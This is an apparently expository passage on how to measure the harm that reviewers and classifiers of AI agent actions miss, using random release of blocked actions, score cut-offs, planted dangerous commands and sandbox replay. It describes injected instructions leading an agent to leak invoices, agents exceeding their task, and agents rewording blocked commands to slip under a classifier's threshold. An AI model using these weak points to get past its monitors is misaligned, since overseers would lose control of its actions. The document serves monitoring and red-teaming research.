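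Sometimes actions cause harm only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hostile instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did earlier.

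In a study with 80 volunteers, people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the action. They approved 32.5% when they also saw the exact command, the user's original restrictions and a full history. An analyst needs the same history to label the action correctly. With Codex, the agent might copy the invoices inside the sandbox, in which case the reviewer would see only the request to send them. If the analyst records one outcome for the whole session, they don't have to decide which of the two actions did the harm.

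### How many actions a comparison needs

Serious harm from agents is probably rare, so comparing reviewers takes a lot of data even when every assumption holds. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 99% of actions, a stricter one approves 98%, and 1% of the actions on which they differ are harmful. In 10,000 actions, the lenient reviewer approves 100 more, one of which is harmful. If the stricter reviewer approves one harmful action in the 10,000 (0.01%), the lenient one approves two (0.02%).

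The standard formula for the number of actions each reviewer must handle is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reviewers' rates of missed harm per action. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.02% and 0.01%, n is about 235,000 actions per reviewer, and we would expect about 47 missed harms for one reviewer and 23 or 24 for the other.

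In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions reached the reviewer. At that rate, 470,000 reviewed actions would require about 6.5 million agent actions. A large AI company could collect that many, but most of its customers would find it hard. Somebody would also have to find the 70 or so harms among them.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Actions per reviewer |
|---|---|
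| No change | 235,000 |
| Approval rates differ by five points instead of one | 22,000 |
| People discover only half of the harms | 471,000 |
| Actions come in sessions of 50, with a correlation of 0.02 in harm within a session | 466,000 |
| Harms are ten times as common | 23,500 |

A larger gap in strictness helps most, if 1% of the additional actions are still harmful. A much stricter reviewer will probably also block many safer actions, which would lower that share and raise the number needed. The fourth row shows why grouping actions into sessions matters. An agent that has misunderstood its task may take several harmful actions, so 50 actions from one session contain less information than 50 from different sessions.

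Even 235,000 actions per reviewer would give only a rough estimate of the marginal harm rate. The true rate in the example is 1%, but a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 1.7%. If a company considers one serious harm as bad as 100 false blocks, it should approve these actions if the rate is 0.3% and block them if it is 1.7%.

A company could also count milder harms, such as changes that users had to undo. If these were ten times as common as serious harms, it would need only about 23,500 actions per reviewer. But a reviewer that is better at preventing milder harms may not be better at preventing serious ones, and the company would need data on serious harms to find out.

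## Approving some blocked actions at random and using score cut-offs

A company that runs its own review system can create the variation it needs instead of looking for accidental differences between reviewers. It has four main ways to do this, one of which reveals no new outcomes.

| What the company does | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Sends each action to a randomly chosen reviewer | Outcomes of actions that some reviewers block and others approve |
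| Draws the classifier's blocking threshold at random | Outcomes of actions that score between the lowest and highest thresholds |
| Approves a small random share of would-be blocks | Outcomes of any kind of action it is willing to release |
| Runs a second reviewer in shadow | Which actions the two reviewers disagree about |

Assigning actions to reviewers at random produces data like those in our main example, where we observe no outcomes for the 200 actions in every 10,000 that even the lenient reviewer blocks.

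Random thresholds serve the same purpose with a single classifier. Suppose the classifier gives each action a risk score, and the company picks a threshold at random between 50 and 70 for each session, with every value equally likely. An action that scores 65 then runs whenever the threshold is above 65, which happens a quarter of the time. Monotonicity holds by design, but actions that score above 70 never run.

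A shadow reviewer judges the same actions as the live reviewer, but its decisions have no effect. If it would approve 100 actions that the live reviewer blocked, the company learns that the two disagree about those 100, but not which of them is right. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a system at Uber that monitors a customer-facing agent's traffic in shadow mode before it blocks anything. They use this period to find legitimate requests missing from the system's list of permitted requests. If no other reviewer is blocking actions during such a period, every action runs, so the company can observe every outcome but has no protection.

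### Weighting each outcome by its probability

Suppose the strict reviewer decides to block 1,000 of 10,000 actions, and the company's software then approves 5% of those 1,000 at random. Fifty blocked actions therefore run, and 6 (12%) do harm, which implies that about 120 of the 1,000 were harmful. With only 50 outcomes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, or 56 to 238 harmful actions.

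The general formula also works when different actions have different chances of running:

estimated number of harmful actions = Σ Yᵢ ÷ eᵢ

The sum covers every action that ran. Yᵢ is 1 if action i did harm and 0 if it didn't, and eᵢ is the probability that the system would let it run. The 9,000 actions the reviewer approved had a probability of 1, so their 40 harms count once each. The released actions had a probability of 1/20, so their 6 harms count 20 times each, or 120 in all. The total is 40 + 120 = 160, and the strict reviewer's detection rate is 120 ÷ 160, or 75%.

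The formula is right on average because a harmful action with a 1-in-20 chance of running adds 20 to the sum one time in 20 and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. Analysts use the same weights when they fill in missing outcomes from recorded features, but there they have to estimate the probabilities, while here the company sets them. A random number decides which blocked actions run, so the reviewer's private knowledge can't bias the result.

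The company must log each action's release probability when it makes the decision. Suppose it releases 5% of blocked actions in March and 10% in April, and sees 6 harms among March's releases and 12 among April's. Dividing each count by that month's release rate gives the correct estimate of 120 harmful blocked actions in each month, or 240 in all. An analyst who assumed a 5% rate for both months would get 360.

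The probability must also be above zero for every kind of action the estimate is meant to cover. If the company never releases blocked payments, no released action can represent them, and the sum leaves them out without any warning.

### Whose blocks to release

The 50 releases let through 6 harms and 44 harmless actions that the reviewer would have blocked. A company that considers one harm as bad as nine false blocks would value the net loss at 6 × 9 − 44, or 10 false blocks. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many releases, which would let through about 24 harms.

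If the company has only the strict reviewer, the log alone is consistent with any detection rate from 0 to 96%, and the 50 outcomes from these releases narrow that range to between 58% and 86%. The releases add almost nothing for a company with all three reviewers, because random assignment had already put the rate between 67% and 87.5%.

That company would do better to release some of the 200 actions the *lenient* reviewer blocked. Suppose it releases a quarter of them, and 10 of those 50 do harm. This implies 40 harmful actions among the 200, and again 160 in all.

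| | 50 of the strict reviewer's 1,000 blocks | 50 of the lenient reviewer's 200 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Harms let through | 6 | 10 |
| Harmful actions per 10,000 (95% interval) | 96 to 278 | 142 to 186 |
| Strict reviewer's detection rate | 58% to 86% | 72% to 79% |
| Lenient reviewer's detection rate | 0 to 57% | 16% to 36% |

The lenient reviewer's log already contains the outcomes of the other 9,800 actions, so sampling uncertainty applies to only 200 actions instead of 1,000. Because of random assignment, the result also improves the estimate for the strict reviewer. (As before, this treats the counts in the original logs as exact.) However, the lenient reviewer probably blocks only the most alarming actions, so the 10 harms may be worse than the 6.

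### How a payments company does it

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk posted in 2018, Manapat explains how Stripe used random approval to evaluate its fraud model. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, which can't happen if Stripe blocked the payment. Manapat describes retraining a model a year after the old one began blocking payments, and finding that the new one looked much worse. Manapat attributes the drop to the old model's blocks, which had removed much of the fraud from the new model's data, rather than to fraudsters adapting, which is a common explanation.

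Stripe's simplest remedy was to let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked. It later made the probability of letting a payment through depend on its score, so that it released a larger share of payments just above the blocking threshold and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. Manapat compares this to spending a budget. If the risk team agrees to let through $10,000 of fraud a month, the company should spend most of it on payments for which the model's prediction is uncertain.

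Releasing a smaller share of blocked actions as their scores rise reduces harm but makes the estimate of total harm less precise. Suppose that 800 of the strict reviewer's 1,000 blocked actions are borderline, and 40 of those are harmful. The other 200 have high scores, and 80 of those are harmful.

| Release rate | Expected harms let through | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all blocks | 6 | 48 |
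| 6% of borderline blocks, 1% of high-scoring blocks | 3.2 | 92 |
| 2.7% of all blocks | 3.2 | 66 |

With the sloping rate, only about two high-scoring actions run, and each counts 100 times. Manapat's team had this problem when it tracked its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window. The figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left. In the last row of the table, a lower uniform rate lets through as many harms as the sloping one and gives a better estimate of the total. The slope makes more sense if high-scoring actions do more damage when they go wrong, or if the company mainly wants to know where to put its threshold.

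A fraudster may try the same card ten times, so Stripe has to release or block the whole payment session rather than each attempt separately. Agents also retry blocked commands, so a company should make one random draw per session and apply the result to every retry.

An analyst can use the released payments to test any number of new models or thresholds, because each payment's outcome and weight don't depend on the rule being tested. An ordinary trial would have to use each new rule to approve or block real payments.

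### Lenders that approved rejected applicants

Online businesses commonly approve a fixed share of transactions regardless of score, according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021). The researchers, who work at the travel company Booking.com, warn that such a control group is expensive because it deliberately lets fraud through. They don't say how large it is or what it costs, but several lenders have published their own figures.

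Kreditech, a German lender, granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as borrowers accepted in the usual way. The lender normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If the 1,967 were typical of all applicants, those it rejected would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it accepted.

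Lenders can also use randomly approved loans to test cheaper methods. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used a sample of these loans to check methods of guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid. The guesses improved the models' predictions only modestly. Correcting the way lenders evaluate their models helped more, and the researchers estimate that using the corrected evaluation to choose an acceptance rate would raise profit by about 8%. They also found that testing such methods only on previously accepted borrowers gives misleading results.

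In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) ran an experiment with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too cautious. Staff divided the applicants they had rejected into 787 "marginal" cases and 705 "egregious" ones, such as suspected frauds. A computer then randomly picked marginal applicants for staff to approve, giving each a 25% or 50% chance depending on their credit score. It never picked an egregious one.

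The lender made 172 extra loans in this way. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of them in full, compared with 76.4% of ordinary loans to new customers, but the extra loans still appear to have been profitable. The experiment also measured how false blocks harmed applicants. Six to twelve months later, applicants the computer had chosen for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than those it had not, and their households were less likely to have gone hungry.

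But staff followed only 53% of the computer's instructions to approve, and their pay gave them a reason to avoid risky loans. They probably refused the applicants who worried them most, so the 172 borrowers may have been safer than marginal applicants in general. A loan's true probability of approval was the computer's 25% or 50% multiplied by the unknown chance that staff would comply. The company will have the same problem if reviewers can veto agent actions that were approved at random.

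Karlan and Zinman's *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes a later experiment at a bank near Manila, in which software scored applicants from 0 to 100 and showed loan officers only whether to approve. Staff didn't know that chance affected any of the decisions.

| Score | Probability of approval | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 31 | 0% | 166 |
| 31 to 45 | 60% | 1,601 in these two bands |
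| 46 to 59 | 85% | |
| Above 59 | 100% | 391 |

The bank wrote off 7.4% of the loans in the study. The approval probabilities in the two middle bands were high, so each loan there would count only 1.2 or 1.7 times, and no single default could distort an estimate. The bank could afford to approve applicants at such high rates because its loans averaged $225.

### Which blocked actions a company may release

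A bank's loss when a borrower defaults is limited to a known sum, but the damage from an agent's command may have no such limit. A company should approve a blocked action only if it can undo the damage, contain it, or compensate whoever suffers it. For example, it could save a copy of a branch before letting the agent delete it. If the branch turns out to hold a colleague's work, the company can record a harm and restore the branch, so it learns the outcome with little disruption.

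The people put at risk by releasing blocked actions may not be the people who benefit from what is learned. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in online payments, a false block harms a legitimate buyer, while a missed fraud harms sellers and the platform. Releasing blocked payments therefore helps some buyers but puts sellers at risk. If the risk falls on a company's customers who never agreed to take part, compensating them is a weaker justification.

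Some actions should never run as an experiment, such as a command to erase the only copy of a customer database. Even a release rate of one in 10,000 is too high, because one such command will eventually run. The probability of releasing these actions must be zero, so random approval can't measure how well a reviewer catches them.

That exclusion can leave most of the uncertainty in place. Suppose the 200 high-scoring blocks in our example are too dangerous to release. The company releases 5% of the other 800, and 2 of those 40 actions do harm, which implies 40 harmful actions among the 800. The number of harmful actions among the 200 could be anything from 0 to 200, so the strict reviewer's detection rate could be anywhere from 50% to 86%, even before allowing for sampling error. For the excluded actions, the company has to use bounds or run them in a sandbox.

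### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) used Facebook's existing cut-offs to study how deleting a comment affects what people post next. They chose this over a randomised experiment because, they argue, exempting some users from moderation would leave up comments that could harm others, and malicious users could exploit the exemption.

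Facebook's classifier scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment if its score passed one cut-off and deleted it if the score passed a higher one. Comments that scored just below and just above the higher cut-off were nearly the same, but Facebook was much more likely to delete the ones above. Any sudden change in later behavior at that score is therefore probably due to deletion.

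Other systems and users' reports could also lead Facebook to delete a comment below the cut-off or keep one above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in the outcome at the cut-off ÷ jump in the share deleted at the cut-off

We used this same ratio to compare lenient and strict reviewers. In effect, a lenient reviewer judged the comments below the cut-off and a strict one judged those above it.

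The data covered 412 million comments that 1.3 million American adults posted from June to August 2022. The researchers compared comments within five percentage points of each cut-off and gave the closest ones the most weight. A wider range would have included more comments, but less similar ones.

| Outcome | Average just below the cut-off | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders: comments over the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |
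| First-time offenders: further comments that Facebook hid or deleted | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| Threads with up to 20 comments: later comments | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| Same threads: later comments that Facebook hid or deleted | 1.5 | −0.95 |

After four weeks, the researchers no longer found a significant fall in how much first-time offenders posted, but the fall in their rule-breaking had lasted. Deleting a comment had no significant effect in longer threads, and hiding one had no significant effect in threads of any length. The figures count only the rule-breaking that Facebook acted on, so users who learned to word their threats more carefully would also seem to have improved.

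These results apply to comments that score close to the cut-off. Deleting an angry joke that barely qualifies could have quite different effects from deleting a real threat with the highest score. Facebook had already hidden most comments just below the higher cut-off, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone.

The same limits apply to payment fraud. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes an online merchant that scores payments from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves those below 500, which are 82.1% of the total, and rejects the 3.2% that score 617 or more. Analysts review most of those in between. Comparing payments on either side of 617 would show how automatic rejection differs from an analyst's review near that score, but not for payments that score 900.

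For agents, a cut-off is most useful for measuring what happens after a block, because blocked agents often try something else. Approvals just below the cut-off already show how dangerous the actions themselves are. Suppose a classifier blocks actions that score 50 or more. Harm occurs in 60 of 1,000 sessions whose first borderline action scores just under 50, and in 25 of 1,000 sessions whose first borderline action scores just over 50. If the share of these actions that the system blocks jumps from 5% to 90% at the cut-off, then blocking prevents harm in about 4.1% of such sessions (the 3.5-point drop in the harm rate divided by 0.85). This is less than the 6% harm rate below the cut-off because some agents do harm even after a block.

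The comparison fails if agents or users can manipulate an action's score. If an agent rewords a blocked command until it scores just below the cut-off, that range will fill with actions that belong above it. The company can partly avoid this by using only the first attempt in each session. Random thresholds also help because the agent can't tell in advance which score will be low enough. They also let the company observe outcomes over a range of scores instead of only around one cut-off.

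### Learning while deciding

So far the company has released actions at a fixed rate and analyzed them afterward. It could instead adjust its decisions as outcomes arrive, accepting some harm now in return for better decisions later.

Suppose agents begin to propose a new kind of action, and the company thinks it equally likely that 2% or 30% of these actions are harmful. The average risk is then 16%. If the company considers one harmful action as bad as nine false blocks, it should block any action with a risk above 10%. If it considered each action separately, it would therefore block them all and never find out which rate was right.

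The company could instead approve the first 20, then continue only if at most one does harm. Counting each harmless approval as a gain of 1 and each harmful one as a loss of 9, the trial has an expected loss of 12. If the actions are safe, the company has a 94% chance of continuing, and would then gain an average of 0.8 on each later action. If they are dangerous, it has less than a 1% chance of continuing. Averaged over both cases, the expected gain is about 0.37 per later action, so the trial is worthwhile if the company expects at least 33 more of these actions. With 1,000 more, the expected gain is about 356 after subtracting the trial's loss.

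Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a simple version of this choice, in which all cases look alike. Let q be the estimated chance that an action is harmless after n recorded outcomes, and let c be the chance at which approving and blocking are equally good (90% for our company). The value of being able to continue is:

V(n, q) = max{ 0, q − c + γ × [q × V(after a harmless outcome) + (1 − q) × V(after a harmful one)] }

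The zero is the value of blocking from now on. The term q − c is the expected gain or loss from approving the next action, and the part in square brackets is the value of what the company can do once it knows the outcome. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later gains count for less than present ones.

Wei proves that the best policy starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, because each new outcome adds less information. Eventually it may be best to stop approving. The company then sees no new outcomes, so its estimate never changes and it never starts approving again. In our example, the company has a 6% chance of permanently blocking a safe kind of action through bad luck.

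If the future counts as much as the present and has no end, the best policy always keeps some chance of approval. Wei also describes earlier work showing that a fixed cut-off can lead later policies to keep repeating its mistakes, while a policy that sometimes approves at random can find better ones. But this reasoning assumes that every harm is limited and that later gains can outweigh it. The harm from a catastrophic action may outweigh anything learned later.

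Where cases differ, a company can choose which ones to learn from. Tax and colleagues suggest approving transactions where the expected loss is low or the model is most uncertain. Insurers must instead choose which claims to investigate, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that an insurer that investigates only the claims its model already flags may never learn to recognize new types of fraud.

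Learning is much safer when the cautious choice is the one that reveals the outcome. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study when an agent should ask a person or a tool for help. Asking is the cautious choice, and it is also the only way to find out whether help would have improved the answer. Under their algorithm, the agent always asks when a score is above a threshold. Below the threshold, it asks with a small probability μ, and the algorithm weights those results by 1/μ, as Stripe did.

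They prove that the share of useful help the agent misses stays close to a chosen target. The margin of error depends on μ multiplied by the number of cases where help would be useful, and it shrinks as that product grows. Halving μ therefore roughly doubles the number of such cases needed for the same guarantee. They tested the method with three older language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. In all 12 combinations of model and task, at least one version of the method asked for help less often than the model did when it decided for itself, while missing about as much useful help.

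In this setting, exploring takes time and money but doesn't expose anyone to a dangerous action. A company could do the same by sending a random 2% of the actions its classifier approves to a careful human reviewer before they run. If the reviewer can recognize harm, the company could estimate how much harm the classifier misses and prevent some of it. It wouldn't learn how many blocks were mistaken.

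## Planted dangerous actions and sandbox replay in red-teaming

A company can't run a command that would erase its only customer database just to find out whether the reviewer was right to block it. It can still learn how the reviewer handles such commands by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A red team can write a dangerous command, plant it among real requests, and see whether the reviewer blocks it. The command never has to run, because the red team already knows what it would do. The red team can also copy a blocked action into a sandbox, run it there, and watch what happens.

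Planted actions and sandbox replay both supply outcomes missing from the live log, but the test cases may not resemble those the reviewer sees in deployment. Agents' own mistakes often look reasonable, like the command to delete remote branches, but a red team that wants indisputable labels will tend to write obviously dangerous commands.

The detection rate a red team reports can depend heavily on which actions it plants. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action blocked 79% of the assistant's attempts to announce publicly that the user was traveling, but only 12% of its unrequested calls to an airport to confirm a flight. A red team that planted only announcements would report a detection rate nearly seven times as high as one that planted only phone calls.

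### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

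The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). They agreed on 247 commands, blocking 137 and approving 110. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that the classifier approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
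| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and the testers, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it approved. The commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to recognize as dangerous.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But each session contained only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Giving everyone a session of the same length, with the planted command at a random point, would separate fatigue from differences between people.

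The 13.6% and 89% detection rates come from a staged test, not ordinary use. The testers were working on an artificial project and had nothing at stake, so developers whose own databases were at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were blatant, which probably helped the classifier. It missed 11% of them, whereas Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions that arose in the deliberately ambiguous tasks of Yang and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only ten, the classifier's score would be based on only those ten examples, however many testers saw each one.

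The experiment didn't measure false blocks, so a tester who denied every prompt would have had a perfect score. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected routine prompts at that rate, they were about 4.5 times as likely to reject the dangerous one, which suggests they were paying some attention. Yan measured both kinds of error and found that people who decided on every action blocked 60% of overreach and let 94% of required actions run.

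Given the gap between 13.6% and 89%, the classifier is almost certainly better than people like these testers at stopping blatant commands, but the experiment provides much less evidence about subtle ones.

### Approval fatigue and the effect of rarity

Anthropic attributes the testers' low score to approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider this fatigue a core vulnerability of systems that ask for permission.

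People approve dangerous actions for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran on automatic approval, often because users wanted to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an alert reader might have approved it.

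If fatigue matters, sending a person more actions can reduce protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of human attention, but doesn't test the model on people. We can illustrate the argument with Anthropic's figures. Suppose an agent proposes ten dangerous actions in a day. One filter sends a person 20 prompts, including eight of the dangerous actions, and the person catches 17% of those eight, or about 1.4. Another filter sends 500 prompts, with all ten dangerous actions spread evenly among them. If the person catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they catch about 0.6.

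People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even if they aren't tired. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured this by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in the workload showed cancer, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted one. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

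| | About 1% with cancer (clinic) | 50% with cancer (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, and in the laboratory at least one of the six found each of them. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but we would expect doctors to take more care in the clinic, where they believe the patients are real. The difference in false alarms could be chance, though it fits the pattern described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. When targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms, which in our terms means that reviewers become more lenient.

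A red team that plants many dangerous actions in a short session will therefore tend to overestimate how well people detect rare ones. This may partly explain why Yan's participants, for whom 7 of 18 actions were overreach, did so much better than Anthropic's testers. But another result from Yan's study is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In another group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, so 7 of the 10 remaining prompts were overreach. People in that group blocked 54% of the overreach, no more than the group that saw all 18 actions.

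### Planted images in airport screening

Airports have used planted cases for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally project a stored image of a gun or bomb onto a passenger's bag, and a screener who misses too many must retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of these images. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images, and 34% seemed unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them. Among images projected onto loose items in a tray, 65% seemed unrealistic, compared with 8% for bags.

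The researchers conclude that the 88% probably overstates detection of real threats. They still consider the images useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who catch more of them also do better on a certification test. A company could likewise use easy planted cases to rank its reviewers, provided those best at catching easy cases are also best at catching hard ones.

Keeping tests secret is also difficult. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), testimony from the US Congress's auditor, reports that airport security staff ran tests in which local people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse at most of them. Early results suggested that word of the local tests had leaked. Good Morning America reported in 2017 that undercover federal teams had got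 weapons or explosives past screeners 95% of the time two years earlier. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, since the teams tested whole checkpoints in another country, but it shows how much results can differ between tests.

Planting cases can also change the reviewer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared on 10% of screens. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary screens made the students better at finding the ordinary Ts. When there were two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted more often. A company that plants leaked passwords may therefore make its reviewers better at noticing passwords but not dangerous database commands, and the improvement may fade if the company stops planting them. Planting may also help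 less than other remedies. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it worked no better than having two people check each image.

### Detection rates for automatic reviewers

Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI tests Auto-review, its automatic reviewer, on synthetic cases because the company's own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of cases in which an agent went too far while trying to help, and 99.3% of cases in which hostile text had misled the agent. It scored 96.1% on a third test, MonitoringBench.

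The 96.1% rate is easier to reach than the others because a sequence counts as a success if Auto-review would reject at least one of its actions. A reviewer with an independent 48% chance of rejecting each action would also score 96% on sequences of five actions.

The 99.3% covers three categories of attack. Including the other categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, lowers it to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were cases Auto-review considered too minor to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If so, some of the planted cases weren't dangerous enough to block, and the 90.2% understates how well Auto-review did. The outcome of a planted case is known only if the red team labeled it correctly.

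A company can also overstate a detection rate by tuning its reviewer on the test cases. To avoid this, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened its reviewer, a classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught.

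Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fit the classifier to the shared examples. But the 7% includes attacks Anthropic had tuned against, so the rate for unseen attacks alone may be somewhat higher. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

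### Combining planted cases with the live log

The live log records missed harms but not the detection rate, and planted cases provide a detection rate but not the number of real harms. Together they give an estimate of the total. Since missed harms equal the total multiplied by the share that gets through:

total harmful actions = missed harms ÷ (1 − detection rate)

The strict reviewer in our example missed 40 harmful actions. If this reviewer blocks 74% of planted cases, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.26, or about 154 harmful actions per 10,000.

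If the reviewer instead blocks 90% of planted cases, the estimate is 400, which is impossible because the lenient reviewer's harmless approvals limit the total to 320. Barring sampling error, the planted cases were easier to catch than real ones. The highest detection rate consistent with the logs is 87.5%, so a rate on planted cases only 2.5 percentage points above that limit is enough to reveal the problem.

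A company with several reviewers can run a second check by comparing their miss rates on the planted cases. Random assignment gives all three reviewers the same number of harmful actions, of which the lenient one misses 120, the middle one 80 and the strict one 40. If the planted cases are typical, the reviewers' miss rates on them should also be in the ratio 3:2:1. If the lenient reviewer misses 40% and the strict one 10%, the planted cases aren't typical. Miss rates of 30%, 20% and 10% pass this check but fail the previous one, because they imply a total of 400 harmful actions per reviewer. Cases that pass both checks may still be unrepresentative, but the company has at least tested them against its logs.

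It is better to estimate the total from the lenient reviewer than from the strict one. For a detection rate d measured on n planted cases, the standard error of the total, as a fraction of the total, is approximately:

√( d ÷ [(1 − d) × n] )

This grows quickly as d approaches 1. If there are really 154 harmful actions, the lenient reviewer catches 22% of them.

| Reviewer | Planted cases | Detection rate | Estimated total (95% interval) |
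|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 74% | 116 to 230 |
| Strict | 1,000 | 74% | 139 to 172 |
| Lenient | 100 | 22% | 139 to 172 |

A hundred planted cases for the lenient reviewer give as precise an estimate of the total number of harmful actions as a thousand for the strict one. The lenient reviewer's estimate is also less inflated if the planted cases are too easy to catch. If easy cases raise each reviewer's measured detection rate by ten percentage points, the lenient reviewer's estimate rises to about 176 and the strict reviewer's to 250. The company can use the lenient reviewer's estimate to calculate the strict reviewer's detection rate. A total between 139 and 172 implies that the strict reviewer catches between 71% and 77% of harmful actions. These intervals treat the counts in the logs as exact.

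The formula is nearly useless for very good reviewers. It gives 100 harmful actions for every missed one if the detection rate is 99%, but only 50 if the rate is 98%, and a company would need thousands of realistic planted cases to distinguish those two rates.

### Running actions in a sandbox

A sandbox lets the company use real blocked actions instead of invented ones. The company can restore a copy of the system as it was when the agent proposed the action, run the action and look for damage. This could provide the missing outcomes for the 200 actions that even the lenient reviewer blocked.

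The sandbox will miss some harm because it doesn't contain the colleagues, customers and outside servers that the real action would have affected. The company can estimate how much by running approved actions in the sandbox and comparing the results with their known real outcomes. Suppose that 90 of the 120 harmful actions the lenient reviewer approved cause visible damage in the sandbox, as do 30 of the 200 blocked actions. If three quarters of harmful blocked actions also cause visible damage there, about 40 of the 200 were harmful. Adding the 120 that were approved gives a total of about 160 harmful actions. The three-quarters rate may not hold for blocked actions if reviewers block mainly because of effects on the outside world.

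A red team can also run whole tasks with and without a guard, starting from identical copies of the system. This shows what agents do after the guard blocks an action, which a test of single actions leaves out. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) did this for 45 computer tasks that an agent could complete either safely or by a harmful shortcut. They determined each outcome from the final state of files and settings.

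| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with harm | 17 | 15 |
| Halted by the guard | – | 2 |

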